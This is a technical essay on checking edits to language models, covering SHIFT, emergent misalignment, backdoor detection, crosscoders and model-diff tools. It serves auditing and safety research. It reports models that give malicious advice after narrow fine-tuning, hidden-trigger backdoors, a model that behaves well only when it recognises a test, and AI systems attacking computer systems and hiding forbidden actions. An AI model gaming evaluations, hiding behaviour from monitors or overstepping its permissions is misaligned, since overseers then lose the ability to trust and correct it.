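A failed check should also help developers work out what went wrong. If the unwanted behaviour continues, the search probably missed some of the components. If unrelated behaviour changes, the edited component probably did more than the explanation covered. If the model stops using age but starts using date of birth, the edit was too narrow. By contrast, a developer whose fine-tuning run fails often learns only that the examples didn't work.

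One proposed method, however, would make the check less independent. A second model, which Barez calls the investigator, would be trained to answer questions about the first model's activations, such as whether hair colour is influencing a recommendation for surgery. The system would adjust the first model's weights until the investigator answers "no", then query the investigator again to confirm the correction. But the adjustment may produce a "no" without removing the influence. A safer check would be to change the hair colour in the patient's notes and see whether the recommendation changes. The agenda also includes behavioural tests, which matter most for edits made in this way.

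### What the explanation has to cover

A correct explanation can still fail to support the claim that a developer cares about. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (Ripa, 2023) describes some researchers' hope that, with good enough interpretability tools, a developer might find the process by which a model pursues a goal and point it at a better one. Ripa doubts that editing facts, which is what most methods do, could achieve anything similar.

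Ripa's example is a chatbot that must not help people find poisonous mushrooms. Its developers list the poisonous species with their habitats, and edit the model to replace each fact with a random alternative. Even if every edit passes inspection, the model could still use general knowledge about mushrooms to tell users that foraging is easy and safe, and a user could restore the missing facts by pasting in a document. The list may also omit an association that reveals the deleted facts. A list of deleted facts doesn't support a claim about the chatbot's behaviour, because it doesn't identify what produces that behaviour.

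### SHIFT, a worked example

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, came closer to this with SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features a classifier relies on and removes those unrelated to its task. They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training example correctly by recognising profession, gender, or some mixture of the two.

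The classifier was linear and took as input the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, averaged over the words of each biography. The team then tested it on a second set of biographies with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

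SHIFT has to fix this without the second set. The first step is to find the sparse autoencoder features that the classifier uses. If $a$ is a feature's activation and $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for biography $x$, the feature's effect is

$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

A large positive value means the classifier does worse without the feature. Calculating this value exactly for every feature would take too many runs, so the team estimated it from gradients and kept the features with the largest effects, 67 in all.

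The researchers then examined all 67 features, looking at the passages from a large general collection of text that activated each one most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-associated words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN", and they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant and ablated them. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the original, biased biographies without changing the language model or the ablations.

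The table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy on the balanced set. A score of 50 for gender means the answers are unrelated to gender. The last column gives each classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
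| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, which had the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. Most of the improvement came from the ablations. Choosing features by the researchers' interpretation of them worked about as well as choosing them with the labels. When the team instead used the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, and ablated those, the result was no better for profession and worse for the worst-performing group.

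On the training data, a classifier that uses gender gives the same answers as one that uses profession, so no test on that data can distinguish them. But someone who reads the features and knows what the classifier is for can see that "née" shouldn't count towards being a nurse. A tester who suspected the problem could also expose it without reading the features, by writing a biography of a male nurse, so reading them helps most with cues that nobody has suspected. The experiment is weaker evidence on this point than it looks, because the researchers who read the features had built the gender cue into the data themselves.

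Marks and colleagues want to address a larger problem, which is that when people train a model by rating its answers, a right answer gets the same label as one that only looks right to the rater. If raters can't tell the two apart, nobody can assemble the equivalent of a balanced set, and more training on ratings can't separate them either. Examining what the model relies on might make it possible to separate them.

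The task was easier than it would be in a modern language model because Pythia-70M is tiny, the classifier had only two possible answers, and a person can read 67 features in an afternoon. The autoencoders failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. That remainder stayed in the model, where nobody inspected it, and it could have carried information about gender. Results on the balanced set showed that little of it mattered here, but a developer who needed SHIFT for its intended purpose would have no such set and would have to rely on reading the features.

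The method also depends on components that a person can interpret. When the team tried it with neurons, they found essentially none they could interpret and gave up. Volunteers rated the interpretability of components from 0 to 100, and the features most important to the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons. The volunteers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people may rate the components differently.

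### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The training examples gave little reason to expect this. The requests didn't ask for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original rate of misaligned answers at roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses to a set of open-ended questions, and at 4.7% for an open-weight coding model.

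Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it by fine-tuning on bad advice in fields including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its list began with freelance work and selling valuables. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

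Reading the training examples would not have been enough to foresee this. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that in the original experiments, the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. Wang and colleagues observe that people would describe the training task ("producing insecure code") and the result ("being generally evil") in different terms. A checker who used the developer's description of the task to decide what to test would have tested the model's code and missed the broader change in its behavior.

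A change of this kind can also be very small. Wang and colleagues describe work from 2025 by Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter changes the matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + b\,a^\top$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors that training produces. This is the same form as a ROME edit. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the result in a model with 14 billion weights by training one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice.

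In one experiment, the smallest changes produced the most misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 10.4% at rank 1 and fell steadily to 1.3% at rank 64. It was near zero when they trained all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank change has too little capacity to learn the coding task separately, so training uses a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. This pattern may not hold more widely. It comes from one training run per rank, it didn't appear in the 7B and 14B versions of the model, and the higher-rank adapters also learned the task more fully. When the training data was bad medical advice instead of insecure code, training all the weights of the 32B model produced misaligned answers about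 22% of the time.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good advice corrected a misaligned model and protected it from further bad training, but much of this benefit disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates change substantially with the choice of judge and threshold, and that researchers still disagree about why the misbehaviour spreads. These doubts don't overturn the basic finding, which several teams have reproduced.

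A rank-one adapter has all the formal advantages that supporters claim for interpretability-based edits. A checker can confirm which matrix it changes, write down its two vectors in full, and remove it by deleting one term. But these checks would not reveal that training on financial advice had changed the model's answers on other topics. With ROME, one of the two vectors is the key for a known subject, so prompts that mention the subject should trigger the edit and most others should not. The adapter's vectors are whatever training produced, so they provide no similar basis for predicting which prompts will trigger it.

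The case for interpretability-based edits therefore has to rest on the explanation, not the size of the change. Nor is it enough to edit activations instead of training the model, since *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same broad effect from steering. Fine-tuning may also be explainable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A fine-tuned model with a tested explanation would have much of the same advantage.

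### If the explanation is wrong

Explanations of neural networks are often mistaken, but supporters can argue that a mistaken explanation is still useful if it makes definite predictions, because a test can show that it is wrong. For example, the direction for false refusals in Llama 2 turned out to overlap with the one for justified refusals. Testing on harmful requests exposed the error, and the team could then correct it.

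ROME and MEMIT are a similar case. Edits meant to change one fact about a subject often change others, so the developer's summary of the edit was wrong. But the more detailed account of the component shows that the key stands for the subject as a whole, and anyone who relied on that account would have tested those other facts first.

Researchers have used steering to test an explanation of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. One, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. They proposed that fine-tuning strengthens such features, which the model learned in its original training. If so, adding the feature's direction to a normal model should make it misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model should improve it. They found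 both effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal.

The explanation was still incomplete, because the first steering tests had confirmed that the persona features mattered but couldn't rule out other causes. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a search for features that had become less active. Strengthening several of these again could realign a misaligned model, though many had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when weakened in the original model.

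Another prediction failed. If a persona direction causes the misbehaviour, steering a model away from it during training should reduce that misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while training all the weights on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in a 7B model and from about 19% to about 28% in a 32B model. Steering in random directions caused no such rise. Other interventions on such directions did have the expected effect. Removing the direction from the activations of an already misaligned model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, and an earlier method that removes similar directions during training had reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold. An explanation can predict the effect of one intervention correctly and still be wrong about another, so a checker needs to test it on the kind of edit the developer plans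 to make.

These failures support the argument from refutation, since each team found its error by testing a prediction. But the researchers already knew that these models were misaligned, and they had questions that brought out the misbehaviour. A checker examining a new edit would have neither advantage. The checker may also struggle to say what would count against a vague feature label such as "sarcasm", because so many results are compatible with it.

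A successful edit is also weaker evidence for the explanation than Barez suggests. Barez treats outcomes as the ground truth for interpretability, so if an edit based on a finding fixes the problem, the finding was correct. But an edit may work for a reason other than the stated one, and edits to facts can succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact. An explanation gets stronger support when it correctly predicts something surprising, such as a specific side effect.

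Barez also proposes measuring how far checkers can trust this process. Researchers would plant known faults in models, such as hidden triggers or demographic biases, and see how often the system finds the right components. They would also deliberately introduce side effects and count how many the checks catch. The agenda reports no results from these experiments, so a checker has little basis for starting at 90% confidence in an explained edit, as the earlier calculation did when an explanation replaced about 22,000 tests.

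## The case for comparing the whole model before and after

An explained edit gives a checker both an explanation and a change to verify. Even if the explanation is right, the developer may have altered something else, by accident or on purpose, so the checker still has to look for other changes. The checker could instead set the explanation aside and look for every difference between the original model and the changed one. In principle this works for any change, however the developer made it.

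Some recent changes to models are neither typical edits nor typical fine-tuning. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, to make the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at math without gradients. Astra found a problem in the weights that made the small model get stuck in loops while reasoning, then rewrote 0.016% of the weights, or about 130,000 numbers. The small model's score on a standard set of math problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on a test of instruction-following tripled. Astra reasoned about what the weights do, as an interpretability researcher would, but no fixed formula like ROME's determined the result, and the effects went beyond math. A checker can compare the old and new weights without first deciding what kind of change this was.

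An accurate explanation of one change to a model can also leave out a more dangerous one. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction for refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) ask how a user could tell whether the uploader had also added a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoors did no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger.

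A user who has the original weights can answer part of the question. Removing a direction $r$ turns each affected matrix $W$ into $W - rr^\top W$, so the user can compute what the upload ought to contain and subtract it from the matrix $W'$ that it does contain:

$$E = W' - (W - rr^\top W)$$

If $E$ is zero in every matrix, apart from rounding, the uploader removed the direction and did nothing else to those weights. The user can run this check even if the uploader never published $r$, because every column of $W' - W$ should be a multiple of $r$. The check requires both models and an exact formula for the edit. Fine-tuning has no such formula, and the only way to reproduce a run is to repeat it with the same data and settings. Without a formula, the checker has only the differences between two sets of weights, so a comparison is useful only if there is some way to interpret them.

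### Differences in outputs and activations

It is easier to start with what the two models produce. For a given text, let $p(t)$ be the probability that the original model gives to the next token $t$, and $p^*(t)$ the probability from the changed model. A standard measure of the difference is

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p^*(t)}$$

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The checker doesn't need to know the right answer, so any text can serve as a test, and $D$ picks up small shifts that leave the model's actual answer unchanged. A checker can also put open questions to both models and compare their free-form answers, which are easier to interpret than a number.

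These comparisons still depend on the choice of prompts. A backdoor may leave $D$ close to zero on every text that lacks the trigger. Some remedies for misbehaviour can accidentally hide it in the same way. Researchers tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training data with good data, training the model on good behaviour afterwards, and wording the training prompts so that they seem to request the bad behaviour. Each could leave a model that looked aligned on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad data, such as insecure code.

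Activations can reveal a change even on texts unrelated to it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers ran original and fine-tuned models on random text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first few tokens:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^*(x_i) - h(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is an activation in the original model on text $x_i$, and $h^*(x_i)$ is the corresponding activation in the fine-tuned model. The random texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet adding $d$ to the model's activations made it write text similar in format and content to its fine-tuning data. The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent did more than twice as well at naming the general aim of the training as agents that could only prompt the model, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. The models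 had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights and included some trained on false facts and some with emergent misalignment.

The same researchers suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting, since each model had trained on a narrow set of similar examples. When they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared. Slocum and colleagues mixed in ordinary web pages to curb side effects, and a developer who does the same may also remove the evidence that the comparison relies on. Models altered for research may thus be much easier to interpret this way than the models that companies release, which learn from many kinds of data at once.

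The method may also work poorly on the edits that interpretability researchers make. A ROME edit has its full effect when the activations match the key for one subject, and random text will rarely mention that subject. The average difference would be small, and might reflect the edit's side effects more than its purpose. So although anyone can compare two models however the change was made, a given method of comparison may suit some kinds of change much better than others.

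### Dictionaries trained on both models

An average difference is a single vector, so it can mix together several changes to a model. Sparse autoencoders can separate these changes into features, which is how Wang and colleagues found their persona features. But an autoencoder trained on only one of the two models may have no feature for something that only the other represents.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models. Each feature has a single level of activity $a_j$ for a given token, but two directions, one for each model:

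$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad h^* \approx b^* + \sum_j a_j f_j^*$$

Training minimises the error of both approximations together, plus a penalty that keeps most of the $a_j$ at zero. The checker can then compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\rho_j = \frac{\|f_j^*\|}{\|f_j\| + \|f_j^*\|}$$

A value near one half means both models use the feature about equally. A value near one suggests that the change introduced the feature, and a value near zero suggests that the change removed it. If the lengths are similar but the directions differ, the changed model may represent the same concept in a new way.

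The training penalty can make an existing concept look new to a checker. In the original design, the penalty grows with the lengths of both models' directions for a concept, so each direction has to reduce the error by enough to offset the penalty it adds. If the original model uses a concept only weakly, training may shrink that model's direction to zero. Researchers have found such artefacts in crosscoders that compare chat models with the models they came from, and have changed the training method to reduce them. A "new feature" label is therefore a hypothesis, which the checker can test by looking for the same direction in the original model.

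Crosscoders are also more likely to capture common differences than rare ones, because they learn features that help reconstruct activations across a large collection of text. A change in tone will affect many tokens and probably get a feature, but a changed fact about one company may affect too few tokens to get one. The checker needs to train a new crosscoder, or at least train an old one further, for each changed model, which could take far more computation than an edit to a single matrix.

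### Comparing one neuron at a time

Comparing neurons requires no dictionary. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the new model is a modified copy of neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the old one. Suppose that a neuron's activation is $a$ before the change and $a^*$ after it, and that the vector it adds to the residual stream is $w$ before and $w^*$ after. The change in what it contributes is

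$$a^*w^* - aw = (a^* - a)\,w + a^*(w^* - w)$$

The first term covers changes in how strongly a neuron makes its old contribution, and the second covers changes in the contribution itself. The two cases need different checks. If a neuron that promotes insults has only become more active, the checker can still use its old description to know what to look for, but that description may be wrong if the neuron's output vector has changed.

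In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, to look for the neurons behind the trained behaviour. Researchers had deliberately given these models known faults. Some had backdoors, some had emergent misalignment, and some had gone through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that search for the trained behaviour from the weights, which helps with backdoors because the weights differ from the original's whether or not anyone types the trigger.

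They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from the original training. If this holds generally, checkers could describe a model's neurons once and then look up the ones that each new change affects. The conclusion also agrees with the finding that emergent misalignment strengthens personas the model had learned earlier. However, a new combination of familiar neurons could still produce unfamiliar behaviour.

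Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons using the passages that activate each one most, automated descriptions, and a tool called the J-lens, which interprets a neuron's output vector. They tested these interpretations on tasks with measurable outcomes. Neurons chosen from the interpretations detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. So the interpretations are informative, though someone who has labelled examples of a fault may do better checking for it with an ordinary classifier. Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after unlearning, and most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

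### Training a model to describe its own changes

Ideally, a checker could ask what had changed and get an answer in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned this into a task they could score. Given an original model $M$, a fine-tuned version $M'$ and a question about how they differ, a method must answer it. Researchers normally don't know the true answer, but they can create fine-tuned models with differences they chose themselves.

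Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts by producing thousands of fine-tuned versions $M_1, \dots, M_n$ of one model, each with a question $q_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$ about its change. They then train a single LoRA adapter $A$, which should make any of these models answer correctly. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P\left(y_i \mid q_i;\ M_i \oplus A\right)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the changed model with the adapter attached. To check a new model, the user attaches the adapter and asks the question.

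The first test used 4,760 models with hidden habits. One of them mentioned the National Basketball Association in its answers, but only if the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models, tested it on the other 100, and had a language model score its guesses about each hidden topic from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the changed model what topic it had trained on scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 varied questions scored 1.38. When the questioner already had the secret code, the 20-question method did about as well as the adapter.

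This is strong evidence that a comparison can find what ordinary questioning misses. The adapter also worked on some changes it had not been trained on. When the team replaced the code with an invisible character, the adapter still scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. An adapter trained on rank-one changes could also describe higher-rank changes. When fine-tuning had altered all the weights, it still did well on Google's Gemma3-4B but less well on Qwen3-4B.

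In the second test, the team trained each model on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline without repeating it, and a new adapter had to recover the headline. The adapter did this better than the alternatives, including a summary of a story that the changed model wrote. But when the team swapped the two adapters, neither could describe the other kind of change.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, hidden topic | Qwen3-4B, headline | Gemma3-4B, hidden topic | Gemma3-4B, headline |
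|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Asking the changed model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The low scores are a serious problem for verification, because a checker looking for side effects usually doesn't know what kind to expect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains an unwanted change, and that the tool never raises a false alarm (all the figures here are invented). If the tool would catch 90% of unwanted changes of every kind, silence would reduce the chance to about 1%. If it would catch 90% of the kinds it had trained on and none of the others, and the two groups were equally likely, the chance after silence would be

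$$\frac{0.1\,(0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1)}{0.1\,(0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1) + 0.9} \approx 5.8\%$$

Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size and low diversity of the training data, and think more varied examples may fix it. They asked only one fixed question per adapter, but a general auditor would have to answer many.

The adapters also failed to identify when a hidden habit would appear. The team trained new adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and these got none of 100 right in each of five models. Random guessing would get one in a thousand right on average. Goel and colleagues suggest that this task may be harder in principle. They compare it to a short program that prints "yes" only when its input matches a scrambled code. Anyone can see that the program can print "yes", but it is very difficult to find the input that makes it do so.

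With a ROME edit, by contrast, the record already shows which inputs activate the change, but what the change then adds is hard to read. A method like Diff Interpretation Tuning might describe what it adds, but nobody has yet shown this, since Goel and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. Their adapter also has no access to the original model when producing a description, and it may interfere with the change it is meant to describe.

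Takehi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra examined the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, without using any tools, and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. This offers some hope for a more general method, because a language model that could do the same for large networks could compare two sets of weights without training on examples of each kind of change. But the difference between two versions of a large language model can consist of billions of numbers.

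### Two laboratories change their aims

If researchers could give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, a checker could work out the side effects of an edit in advance. Two of the largest interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had such an account as their long-term goal for years, but both have now turned to other work.

The DeepMind team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They write that near-complete reverse-engineering of a network still feels far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging progress by how accurately and sparsely these could rebuild activations. They now think this was a mistake, because nobody knew how much accuracy a practical use would require. They learned more from tasks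 that could prove them wrong. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also gave poor results on unlearning. These failures count against assuming that readable components can generally be used reliably, although SHIFT shows that this can work in a particular case.

The DeepMind team still expects interpretability to help where other methods fail. Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. Its test scores would have made it look much better than earlier models. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour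 rose to about 8%. They made this edit to test the model and did not need to keep it afterwards. The DeepMind team also wants to explain what drove particular cases of apparent misalignment, and to build monitors that use activations to catch seriously harmful actions.

Nanda and colleagues don't claim that the older goal is impossible or that everyone should abandon it. One critic replied that researchers can rarely predict how basic science will prove useful, so choosing projects by their expected usefulness may steer them away from the most important discoveries. If the critic is right, a full account of how an edit works may still come, but developers have to check changes to their models now.

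Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but it now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

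Lindsey expects interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, trace its causes, and help predict how training will shape a model. Some of the monitors Anthropic already runs build on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. One such tool is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. In one benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that its makers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could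 succeed without seeing the model's training data.

Most of these uses involve finding out what a model is doing, which is closer to checking a change than to choosing one. This somewhat supports the case for comparison, but the teams' reasons also count against it. If nobody can fully explain how one model works, the same is true of the difference between two models, unless that difference happens to be simple.

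### Comparisons have to be readable too

Supporters of interpretability-based edits can reply that comparing two models, like editing one, requires understanding what the components do. A list of a thousand altered neurons doesn't help a checker who can't tell what any of them does. If researchers understand components well enough to interpret the differences between two models, they may also understand them well enough to choose an edit.

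Recent work suggests that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But a reading based only on what activates a neuron can mislead. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name, so a checker relying on that description could miss the effect of changing the neuron.

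*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) tested whether short descriptions could predict what neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token predictions could repair 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, which also matter most, since switching off the weakest 92.2% on each pass raised Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for checking a change that works through a few strongly active neurons. A change spread over many weakly active ones would be harder to interpret, and could still matter for a rare behaviour that barely affects the average error.

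The reply is only partly right, because some comparisons don't depend on dividing the model into separable parts. Diff Interpretation Tuning produces a description of the whole change, and a natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation. But someone has to check these descriptions, just as they would a developer's explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their autoencoder's training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they confirmed their audit findings by other methods. Comparison still has an advantage, because the checker can choose the tool, run it independently, and first measure its accuracy on models with known changes.

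Both sides therefore rely on interpretability but disagree about whether a developer should use it to choose the edit, check it, or both. A developer could fine-tune a model and then compare neurons before and after, which would test the result without limiting how the developer achieved it. Or a developer could use interpretability to choose which components to edit, then test the result from outside. Doing both lets the checker look for a predicted difference and find unpredicted ones, but only if the two steps don't miss the same things. If a developer uses one sparse autoencoder to choose features and again to check the edited model, both steps will miss whatever it fails to capture. Adjusting a model until it passes the tool's check, as Barez's investigator method would, is even worse. It would be safer for the developer to choose the edit with one tool and for an independent checker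 to compare the models with another.

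## Whether finding a component shows where to edit

Researchers who use interpretability to choose an edit assume that if a behaviour depends on a component, that component is the place to edit. They also reason in the opposite direction, taking a change in behaviour after an edit as evidence that the behaviour came from the edited component. Checking an edit by its explanation requires both inferences. If the first doesn't hold, the explanation is no reason to expect the edit to work, and if the second doesn't hold, seeing the edit succeed is no reason to trust what the explanation implies about side effects or untested prompts.

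### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

ROME's developers chose a layer to edit from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing results for a single fact show where to edit that fact. The tests used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing effects peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

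For each fact and each layer $\ell$, the team measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer:

$$T_\ell = \frac{p_{\text{restored},\ell}(o^c) - p_{\text{noised}}(o^c)}{p_{\text{clean}}(o^c) - p_{\text{noised}}(o^c)}$$

They then edited the fact at that layer and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

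$$S_\ell = \frac{p_{\text{edited},\ell}(o^*) - p_{\text{clean}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{clean}}(o^*)}$$

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers where tracing finds a large effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

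The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But tracing did almost as badly where there was more to predict. For success on paraphrased prompts, the layer alone accounted for 27.9% of the variation, and adding tracing raised that to 30.3%. The team got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second collection of facts, and when they looked for facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. Even for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 percentage points.

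The failure may have occurred because inserting a false fact is too different from what tracing measures, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks. Tracing reversal changes the answer to whatever the model gives when noise hides the subject. Fact erasure makes the right answer less likely, and fact amplification makes it more likely. Fact forcing trains the model to give the right answer even when noise hides the subject, which is close to what tracing does by restoring an activation. The table gives the percentage of variation in edit success that each set of information accounts for.

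| Editing task | ROME: layer | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

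Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it added 3.2 points. The effect is too consistent to be chance, but it's small, and developers have little need to make a model produce facts about subjects obscured in its input. Tracing added almost nothing for fact erasure, which matters more to a developer who wants to remove knowledge.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. But they also note that swapping the layers of a language model badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters the sum.

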